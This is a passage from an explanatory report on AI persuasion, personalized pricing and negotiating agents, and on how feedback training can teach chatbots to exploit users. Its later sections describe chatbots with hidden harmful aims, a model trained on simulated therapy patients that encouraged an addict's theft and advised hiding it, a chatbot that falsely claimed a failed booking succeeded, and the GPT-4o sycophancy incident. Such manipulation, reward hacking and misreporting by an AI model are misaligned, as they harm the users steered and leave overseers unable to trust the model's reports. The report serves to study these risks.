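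Factual claims seem to explain much of the models' persuasiveness. Telling a model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be persuasive. Two techniques that depend more on the listener did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experience. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

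### Adapting to a person's pulse

A person's state can change from minute to minute during a conversation, which a fixed profile doesn't capture. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could use such changes. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size, and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

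Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all conversations in which a shift in opinion could be measured, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. These differences are large for a test on so few people, and they come from the right kind of comparison, since the same people talked to the same model with and without the signals.

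However, the chatbot without the signals also had no instructions to adapt, so either could have made the difference. In a preliminary test, judges almost always noticed emotional adaptation when the chatbot had both, but rarely when it had only one. This shows that the signals changed the replies, but not that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. With the signals, it also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, and this firmer style might persuade people regardless of their heart rate. Giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate, as Caffier and colleagues gave readers someone else's appeal, would help show whether the person's own signals matter.

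After participants learned about the signals, the chatbot's advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers always told them at the halfway point, so tiredness or practice could also explain the drop. Telling people did not clearly reduce the effect on their opinions. One participant knew about the measurements but could not tell what the chatbot was doing with them.

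### When the system hides its aim

In the political experiments, the model openly argued for a position. A chatbot that gives advice while secretly serving someone else's interests is closer to what Susser and colleagues call manipulation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to consult an AI adviser about hypothetical problems involving either purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with someone. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral adviser tried to help, a second had the hidden aim of steering the person to a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

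In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second adviser, 41.5% with the third, and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the purchases, they did so in about 60% of cases with each of the two manipulative advisers. The paper gives two figures for the neutral adviser in the purchases, 35.8% in its summary and 28.3% in its results, but the gap is large with either figure. The list of tactics did not significantly change how often people switched.

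Most people who talked to a manipulative adviser still described it as helpful, including 86.8% of those who discussed purchases with the second adviser. Some noticed signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. Among people who discussed purchases, 13.2% noticed such signs with the second adviser and 28.9% with the third, so the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to spot.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger study, partly to check its models against a company safety threshold. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. One group read six cards that favored one side. The other two groups talked with a model that had a hidden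 goal. The model was instructed not to deceive one group and to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, on the other.

The table gives the share of people who switched, among those who began on the other side, and the share who then put some of their bonus money toward their choice. The money went to a donation in the policy task, an investment in the finance task and a trial of the supplement in the health task.

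| Domain and outcome | Read one-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

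The AI was most effective in finance, where both versions beat the cards on both outcomes. In policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version with manipulative tactics changed more minds than the cards, and neither version had a clear effect on spending. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it less engaging, and that the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually convincing. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two.

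These figures measure how much talking to the AI added to the effect of reading one-sided material. They don't show how much of the change came from manipulation, because a conversation can also explain things better than six cards. In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but it did not change significantly more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. The researchers left highly personalized manipulation to future work.

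Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied a more ordinary situation. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States choose a question they might really ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. GPT-4o then talked with them, in some cases with a hidden aim that was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on AI, or beneficial. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had twice the odds of shifting toward the harmful belief. The researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how long the shifts lasted.

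### Predicting whose mind will change

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's belief after the conversation, from the transcript and the person's starting belief. The correlations between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions were somewhat accurate. Adding the person's demographics, personality scores and values made little difference. The correlation for GPT-4o fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424.

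The predictions were far too inaccurate to give anyone control over an individual. Without the profile, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points on a 100-point scale. People's beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down, so predicting no change for anyone would have been off by that much. GPT-4o did less than 1.5 points better than this baseline, and two of the other three models did slightly worse than it.

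Persuasion is also harder than this prediction task. The models read the whole conversation before predicting its result, whereas a persuader has to predict and compare the effects of several possible replies before giving one. A model could predict people's beliefs after a conversation quite well without being able to identify which reply had changed them.

Checking for manipulative language would not be enough to protect users, because a system can steer someone effectively in friendly, unremarkable language. Shen and colleagues scored the conversations with several existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and nearly all of the scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137. Gemini's extra tactics likewise did little to change people's minds about policy.

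### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict arises because the studies compare different things. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares an informed AI with uninformed people, the Google study compares conversation with cards, and Sabour and colleagues compare a harmful aim with a helpful one. None of these comparisons measures the effect of personal data. Studies that do measure it found anything from no detectable benefit to a moderate one, and the largest study found a small benefit.

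The studies also measured different outcomes. Tailored messages scored well in some studies that asked people how persuasive a message was, but in the donation study, ratings and donations led to different conclusions about whether correct personalization helped. A message that seems to fit may please readers without giving them a new reason to act.

Strong generic arguments leave less for personalization to add. If most people find the same evidence convincing, a system that presents it well to everyone will already get most of the persuasive effect, as in the example of the two sales arguments. Researchers who want a highly persuasive AI now often start from such arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) prompted its AI to provide information, because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective. Personal taste may matter more in advertising, where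 there are fewer facts to argue about. That might help explain why Matz and colleagues found a benefit, but nobody has tested this by running the same design on both kinds of persuasion.

Chatbots also personalize their arguments during a conversation. When someone objects that a policy would cost too much, any competent chatbot addresses the cost, whether or not it has a profile of the person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A conversation has room for more facts, but part of its advantage could also come from answering the person's actual objections. If so, an experiment that compares chatbots with and without a profile will underestimate how much they gain from knowing the person, because both learn about the person as they talk.

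Most profiles in these experiments contained only demographics, a personality score or a short statement of opinion. Twins built from demographics alone were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone, so the same facts are unlikely to reveal which argument would persuade someone. Hackenburg and colleagues also supplied people's own reasons for their opinions, and the gain was still small. But results from a nine-minute conversation with a stranger are weak evidence about how persuasive a chatbot would be if it had months of someone's messages and had seen which of its earlier suggestions that person followed.

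The experiments also don't test the effect of timing. The researchers decided when each conversation happened, so no system could wait until a person was vulnerable. The loan offer that reaches Ana when she is exhausted depends on that kind of timing. The headset study comes closest to testing it, since the chatbot could respond to changes in the person's body, but it could not choose when the conversation started.

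It is fairly certain that current AI systems can change what people believe and choose without knowing much about them, and that a system with a hidden aim can do harm even without special tactics. Deleting a user's profile would therefore not be enough to protect them from a chatbot whose owner wants to steer them. It is still unknown whether a detailed, long-term profile would make such a chatbot much more effective.

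### What a long-term experiment would have to show

A useful experiment would run for months and give three groups the same chatbot with the same persuasive aim. In the first group, the chatbot would remember each user. In the second, it would start every conversation with no memory. In the third, it would have the memory of a different user of similar age and background. A fourth group would use a chatbot with no persuasive aim. The comparison between the first and third groups matters most, because having any profile may make a chatbot sound more attentive, but only the first group's chatbot would have true information about the user.

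If knowing a person matters, the chatbot should persuade the first group more than the others, and the difference should grow as it learns more. If the difference appeared on the first day and then stayed the same, that would suggest a few basic facts were enough. If it disappeared when the chatbot could no longer choose when to raise a subject, timing would be the likely cause. The chatbot would also have to try different messages at random in the early weeks. Otherwise it might repeat the mistake of messaging customer A and learn only which users agree with everything.

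The researchers would need to record what people did, such as what they bought or whether they kept up a savings plan, as well as what they said they believed. They would also need to check again after the conversations stopped. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment retained 36% to 42% of their original change in opinion. Repeated conversations might make such changes last longer, or people might learn to give less weight to what the chatbot recommends.

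Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 4 in 100 people accept an offer from the chatbot without a memory and 5 in 100 accept it from the one that remembers them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need nearly 7,000 people in each group. The bank's trial of digital twins was large enough, but it changed more than one thing at once.

Researchers can't ethically steer people toward bad loans for months, but they could study whether a chatbot that remembers participants gets better at helping them reach goals they chose themselves, such as exercising more or taking medicine on time. A large improvement would be good news, but it would also suggest that a lender could use the same kind of memory to influence borrowers. The result would not carry over perfectly, since people may resist a push toward something they don't want. The same design could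 also test whether warnings or other help reduce the chatbot's influence.

Companies with hundreds of millions of users could already run most of this experiment, and may have run parts of it. They routinely assign different versions of a product to users at random, and they hold the long user histories that academic studies lack. Outsiders can't tell from the published research what the companies have learned from any such tests.

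## Using forecasts to set prices and offers

A seller can profit from a forecast without changing anyone's mind. One way is personalized pricing, which means setting a customer's price according to data about that customer. If a shop can estimate the most that a customer would pay for a pair of headphones, which economists call the customer's willingness to pay, it can charge just under that amount. The customer sees the price, hears nothing false about the headphones and buys them willingly, but the headphones are worth little more to the customer than their price.

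### Three buyers and one seller

Suppose three people value a good at 4, 7 and 10, and the good costs nothing to produce. Each will buy at any price up to their own value. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, a price of 4 earns 12, a price of 7 earns 14 and a price of 10 earns 10, so the seller charges 7. The person who values the good at 10 gains 3, the one who values it at 7 breaks even, and the one who values it at 4 doesn't buy.

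A seller with perfect forecasts charges the three buyers 4, 7 and 10, sells to all of them and earns 21. Defenders of personalized prices can point out that the total benefit to buyers and seller rises from 17 to 21, because every buyer now gets the good. Critics can point out that the seller gets all of it, including the 3 that one buyer used to keep. Even the buyer who can now afford the good gains nothing overall, because they pay exactly what it is worth to them.

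A seller's partial knowledge can help or hurt buyers. The table shows the most profitable prices for a seller that can recognize only one of the three buyers and has to charge the other two the same price.

| Whom the seller recognizes | Prices for the buyers who value the good at 4, 7 and 10 | Seller earns | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7, 7, 7 | 14 | 3 |
| The buyer at 4 | 4, 7, 7 | 18 | 3 |
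| The buyer at 10 | 4, 4, 10 | 18 | 3 |
| The buyer at 7 | 10, 7, 10 | 17 | 0 |
| Everybody | 4, 7, 10 | 21 | 0 |

If a seller recognizes the buyer willing to pay 4, it offers that buyer a discount, which harms nobody. If it recognizes the buyer willing to pay 10, that buyer's gain of 3 goes to the buyer willing to pay 7. But if it recognizes only the buyer willing to pay 7, it raises the price for the other two, so the buyers lose their whole gain and the one willing to pay 4 still goes without. The amount of data a seller has is therefore a poor guide to how its customers will fare.

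### Errors and competition

Forecasts of willingness to pay are never perfect. Suppose the seller's estimates are 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half. If it charges its estimate, it loses the sale whenever the estimate is too high and earns 9 on average, which is less than a single price would earn. If it charges 1 less than its estimate, it always makes the sale and earns 18 on average, and the buyers keep 3.

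The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, uses this point to defend personalized pricing. It argues that stores unsure of what a customer will pay often price below their best guess, so in practice personalization looks more like discounts for customers who would otherwise leave. That is a fair description of a seller with poor forecasts, but as the forecasts improve, the seller can set prices closer to its best guess.

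Competition can protect buyers even from accurate forecasts. If a rival sells an identical good, a seller gains little from knowing that a customer would pay 10, because the rival can offer it for 1. If the customer values the rival's version at 8, the first seller can charge about 2 before the customer switches. This protection is weaker when only one seller has good data. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), from the American consumer protection and competition regulator, cites work by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market personalize prices than when all or none do.

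Competition also does little for someone who has no time to shop around. Ana, who is behind on the rent, might accept a loan at 36% tonight because she doesn't expect to find another lender by morning. Urgency can make people willing to pay more even when they have little money. Lenders do have a good reason to charge people different rates because, as the FTC notes, the price of credit has to reflect the risk that the borrower won't repay. But Ana can't tell from her rate whether it reflects that risk or a forecast that she won't shop around.

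### Personalized prices in the field

The best experimental evidence comes from the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which sells subscriptions to employers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports a 2015 experiment in which the company quoted new customers randomly chosen monthly prices. Dubé and Misra then estimated how customers' responses to price varied with what they had entered at registration, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits on offer. Because the prices were random, the experiment was a true test of response prediction.

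According to the model, the best single price was $327, more than three times the $99 that ZipRecruiter was charging. The best personalized prices ran from $126 to $6,292, and Dubé and Misra predicted that these prices would bring in 19% more per potential customer than the $327 price. In a second experiment, the company tried three pricing policies on new customers and capped the personalized prices at $499.

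| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|
| $99 for everyone | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 for everyone | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalized, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

Most of the increase came from discovering that customers in general would pay far more than $99, which a company can learn without data about individuals. Personalization added another 10%, but the evidence for that gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249.

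Dubé and Misra estimated that 63% of customers would pay less under uncapped personalized prices than at $327, but customers' total gain would fall by 25%, because those who paid more would lose more than the others saved. With the $499 cap, the total gain would fall by only 2%. Smaller companies tended to get lower prices, and companies offering generous benefits tended to get higher ones.

The estimated effect on customers depends on which standard price the personalized prices are compared with. ZipRecruiter never adopted $327 as its standard price. Compared with the $249 it did adopt, the capped personalized prices would reduce customers' total gain by 11%, and no customer's recommended price was as low as the original $99. The customers were businesses, so the results may not apply to people buying groceries.

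Even with all the registration data, personalized prices would have earned only 30% of the profit possible with perfect knowledge of each customer. Dubé and Misra also calculated prices for 62 combinations of the data. Customers as a group did worse under every combination than at $327, but they sometimes did even worse when the company used less data.

Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* summarizes a study of taxi rides in Prague that suggests the same, although the study's pricing results are simulated. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues used 1.9 million ride requests on Liftago, an app where drivers bid for each trip and riders choose among the bids. From these choices they estimated how much each rider cared about price and waiting time. They then simulated what would happen if the platform set the prices itself.

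Replacing the bids with a single price per trip, the same for every rider, nearly tripled the platform's profit. It cut riders' total gain by about a third and drivers' profits by about 75%. Personalizing that price then raised the platform's profit by another 8% and the drivers' by 13%, while riders' total gain fell by only 2% to 3%. About 62.5% of riders were better off, but those who cared least about price and waiting lost roughly half their gain. The researchers conclude that the platform's power to set prices is a greater threat to riders than its use of their data.

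They also suggest charging everyone more for a faster pickup instead, which needs no personal data. This captured most of the extra profit from personalizing on waiting time alone, but that profit was only about 1%. A platform that could gain 8% by also using riders' sensitivity to price would still have a reason to profile them.

### What regulators have found

In January 2025, FTC staff published early findings from a study of "surveillance pricing" (FTC, 2025). They examined documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. These suppliers had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops and online casinos. Some of the tools could record a shopper's location, mouse movements and how much of a video they watched. Several suppliers advertised revenue growth of 2% to 5%, and several claimed profit margin increases of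 1% to 4%.

Shops can use such tools to personalize what people pay without changing the listed price. FTC staff gave the hypothetical examples of a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because it expects them to buy anyway, and a shop that shows new parents expensive baby thermometers first. Many of the tools, however, set prices for a whole store or region, and some of the suppliers objected that their products did not set individual prices.

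Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the outgoing majority had rushed out the findings. He closed the study after becoming chair. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the agency now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the suppliers. The 2025 findings show that companies sell tools for personalizing prices, but not how many shoppers have paid more as a result. In an August 2026 draft policy on when sellers must disclose personalized pricing, the FTC still described the extent of the practice as "not well understood". The House Oversight Committee (2026), which has its own inquiry, asked for a briefing on the draft.

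The FTC (2026) announced a new study in October, this time of companies that set prices themselves. It sent orders to JetBlue, Delta, United, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target, and gave them 45 days, until mid-December, to reply. The orders are not accusations, since the FTC can demand information for a study without suspecting a violation.

### The least a worker will accept

The October orders also cover pay. Ferguson wants to know whether companies use personal data to estimate the lowest pay each gig worker will accept. According to Smalley, the FTC said ride-sharing and delivery companies may be basing these estimates on drivers' phone usage and the payments they accepted in the past.

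The same arithmetic applies to pay as to prices. Suppose each delivery brings a platform 12, and three drivers will accept no less than 2, 5 and 8 per delivery, respectively. If the platform has to pay them all the same, it earns the most, 14, by paying 5 and hiring two drivers. The driver who would have worked for 2 gains 3. With perfect forecasts, the platform pays the drivers 2, 5 and 8, hires all three and earns 21.

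Paying each driver the least they will accept could give the lowest pay to the person who most needs the money, because a driver may accept a low offer when their rent is overdue. CCIA argues that personalized discounts can make things more equal, since price-sensitive customers often have lower incomes, but this defense of personalized prices does not apply to pay.

### Bargaining with someone who knows your limit

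People who bargain can at least make a counteroffer, but they still lose if the other side learns their walk-away point, the worst deal they would accept. In one test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an AI agent is selling a used Honda Civic. The owner is asking $15,000 and would take $12,000, but has told the agent to keep that minimum secret. The buyer first asks for the lowest price the owner would accept.

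Suppose this buyer would pay up to $14,000. Both sides gain from any price between $12,000 and $14,000, and if neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near $13,000. A buyer who learns the owner's minimum can offer $12,100 and refuse to go higher. If the owner has no better offer, accepting is still better than not selling, so the leak costs the owner about $900.

Current language models are bad at using this advantage. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and varied which side knew the other's limit. In theory, the informed side should get most of the gain from the deal, but with every model it got less than half. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that knew the buyer's limit got 29% of the available gain, and the buyer got 70%. The uninformed side tended to open with an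 extreme offer, and the informed side moved toward it.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes a similar weakness. Most of the models it tested took little account of how strong their position was, and conceded more when it was strong than when it was weak.

This weakness doesn't reliably protect consumers. The informed models tried to mislead the other side about their own limits, and when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained models to earn more from bargaining, the models got better deals and became less honest. A shop can also post a personalized price without using software that can haggle.

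Two sides could find out whether a deal is possible without revealing their exact price limits. In one condition of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a verifier confirms to the agents that some price would benefit both, but doesn't tell either side the other's exact limit.

### When one side has the better agent

A person can also get a worse deal because the other side's agent is more capable. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees who let AI agents trade their belongings. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting its owner. In two of the four versions of the market, the company randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

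For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the gap could differ between strangers.

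A more capable model does not always get the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one tended to get the larger share. This pattern did not hold between companies, and Alibaba's most capable model did worst as a seller. Capability mattered more for avoiding contracts that lost money for one side, which the weakest group of models agreed to in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none.

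Liang and Xu also told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. The researchers could trace some of the variation in how the agents split the gains to the experiment's design, and these settings accounted for 90% of that part. In standard bargaining theory, the side that loses less by waiting gets the better deal. A forecast that a buyer is in a hurry could therefore be as useful to a seller as an estimate of the most the buyer would pay.

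*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that the seller's choice of model affected prices much more than the buyer's did. Paying for a better agent may therefore not put a shopper on equal terms with the seller.

### Shopping agents that reveal a budget

Even an agent that acts only for its user can reveal what that user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for headphones by talking to a seller's agent. In half of the 720 conversations, the shopping agent had a description of its user, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. The researchers wrote each description to suggest one of six budgets between $50 and $500. In the other half of the conversations, the agent had an exact budget, no description and strict instructions to keep the budget secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the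 user would pay.

With the descriptions, the estimate rose by about $100 for every extra $100 in the intended budget, compared with only $21 with the secret budgets. Deleting every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and finances from the conversations barely helped, as the estimate still rose by $93. The way the agent shopped revealed the budget, for example through the features it asked about and how long it deliberated over a $40 difference.

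The customers were invented, and real people fit such descriptions less neatly. The estimates were also off by $48 on average, so a seller that charged the full estimate would lose many sales. The experiment did not test whether sellers could profit from the estimates. But Alavi and Nozari argue that telling an agent to be discreet won't solve the problem, because the agent reveals the budget by shopping as its user would, which is what the user asked it to do.

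## How training can teach a system to exploit the people it predicts

An AI system can learn to exploit people without anyone at the company planning it, because training favors whatever behavior scores well. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. Language models learn from text in which people manipulate each other, and may imitate it. Developers also train systems to earn approval, clicks or viewing time, and manipulating people can be an effective way to do that.

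By their definition, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its score in training. The system may never act on the incentive, for instance because it has too little data to discover the behavior.

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intention, so these cases fit it awkwardly. Carroll and colleagues cite a looser account, in which someone can manipulate others without meaning to, by pursuing an aim recklessly. Under that account, a company that trains a chatbot to collect thumbs-ups and never checks how it gets them could be manipulating its users.

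### A small gain that training can find

Suppose a company trains its chatbot on user feedback, which means adjusting the model so that it produces more of the replies that users reward. An honest reply earns an average of 0.6 from everyone. A harmful reply, such as telling a gambler that a big win is close, earns 0.9 from the 2% of users who are exploitable and 0.1 from everyone else. The chatbot could follow any of three policies:

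| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.6 |
| Always harmful | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116 |
| Harmful only to exploitable users | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606 |

Targeting raises the average rating by 0.006, or 1%, which a manager watching a chart of user ratings would probably miss. But training adjusts the model using individual conversations, and in a conversation with an exploitable user, the harmful reply is rated 0.3 higher than the honest one. If the model can recognize these users, it can treat the other 98% as before, so their ratings don't fall.

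The model doesn't have to be certain that a user is exploitable. If *q* is the probability that the user is exploitable, given the conversation, a harmful reply earns 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) on average, which exceeds 0.6 once *q* is above 0.625. If *q* starts at 2%, the clues together would have to be about 82 times as common among exploitable users as among others to raise it that far. Four independent clues, each three times as common among exploitable users, would give a factor of 81, just short of the threshold, and a fifth would pass it.

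### Simulated therapy patients

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to get a gain like this in training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In most of their tests, another copy of the same model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated this with new conversations.

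In the main setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented tens of thousands of patients with problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. Each patient came with notes about their history and character, like those in a chatbot's memory. When every patient rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, it learned to do so within a few rounds. In one transcript, it told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that her plan to sell medication from work was clever, and advised her on how to hide it.

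The researchers then made only some patients exploitable, giving them notes suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other patients' notes described them as independent, and they gave higher ratings to sound advice. Even when just 2% of patients were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those patients while still giving the others appropriate advice.

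A note saying that someone is gullible makes them easy to pick out, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious clues. Half of the patients were exploitable. In one version, the notes differed only in the patient's favorite color, which was red for exploitable patients and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than it had with the original notes. In another version, the chatbot could distinguish the patients only by their replies. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable patients and 20% of conversations with the others. A system that targets people on uncertain evidence will therefore also harm some people who would never have rewarded it.

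Some weaknesses are common to all users. In a booking task, the software always failed, but the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking or to talk the user out of the trip. Both tactics exploited the users' ignorance of the error, so they required no information about the users' personalities.

Training barely changed the scores of most models on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and it did not change the scores of the model trained with 2% exploitable patients. General tests are unlikely to contain the clues that trigger the behavior. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers gave the chatbot a private space to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the patient. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

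The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful advice, but it does not measure how many real people would reward it. The researchers wrote the tendency to reward harmful advice into the simulated patients. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. The harmful behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and the remedies the researchers tried were only partly effective.

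### When a model can't tell users apart

A system may learn from exploitable users even if it can't identify them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied a published method for making chatbots more empathetic, in which the reward is a simulated user's emotional reaction. In the method's standard set of simulated users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba with this share set at different levels from zero to 50%. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

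Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Every extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training raised that share by 3 to 4 points. The increase was nearly as large for posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for posters who made no request (13 points). The model could still tell who was at fault about as well as before, but it approved of more people in both groups.

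When the simulated users' wishes were visible during training, the model mostly targeted the users who wanted validation. It sided with nearly all of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users.

In the earlier arithmetic, a model that couldn't tell users apart would stay honest, because harmful replies would lose too much reward with the other 98%. Flattery can lose much less. Suppose an overly agreeable reply earns 0.9 from people who want validation and 0.55 from everyone else, while an honest reply earns 0.6 from both groups. Agreeing with everyone then earns more on average once more than one user in seven wants validation. Hiding people's traits from a system may therefore stop it from singling them out, but the same reward can still teach it to treat everyone a little worse.

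Zhang and colleagues used simulated users and mainly one small model, so the effect could be larger or smaller with real users or other models. They also tested six usable models that others had trained for empathy and released. When posters were at fault and had asked for honesty, five of the six approved of them more often than the models they were built from did.

Audiences can also reward deception without wanting it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users, with 20 personas judging each pair of messages. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. In sales pitches, misrepresentation rose for both models but stayed below 3%. The trained models' product descriptions also appealed to real people, who preferred the one from a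 trained model in 56% of 925 paired comparisons.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In the best-known incident with real users, the system flattered people in general, with no sign that it had targeted anyone. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

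The later account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Neither statement reports an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no test specifically for flattery. The user trial also counted thumbs-ups, which the update's training had rewarded, so a good result could not show whether the model had become more useful or just better at pleasing people.

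OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers at Meta have since found such an effect in a controlled test of 14 models (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*). They gave the models messages in which invented users invited agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

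The same researchers question the idea that people generally reward flattery. In three collections of human judgments, people preferred the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference appeared where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But a model trained on such judgments could learn that agreement is rewarded, and so agree even when the user is wrong.

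### What real users' reactions teach a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart, or "Love", reactions that users can leave on Meta AI's replies. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get one, then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety.

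In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, about 1.28 per 1,000 replies, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes repeatedly when the user wasn't leaving. The training had rewarded goodbyes because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation.

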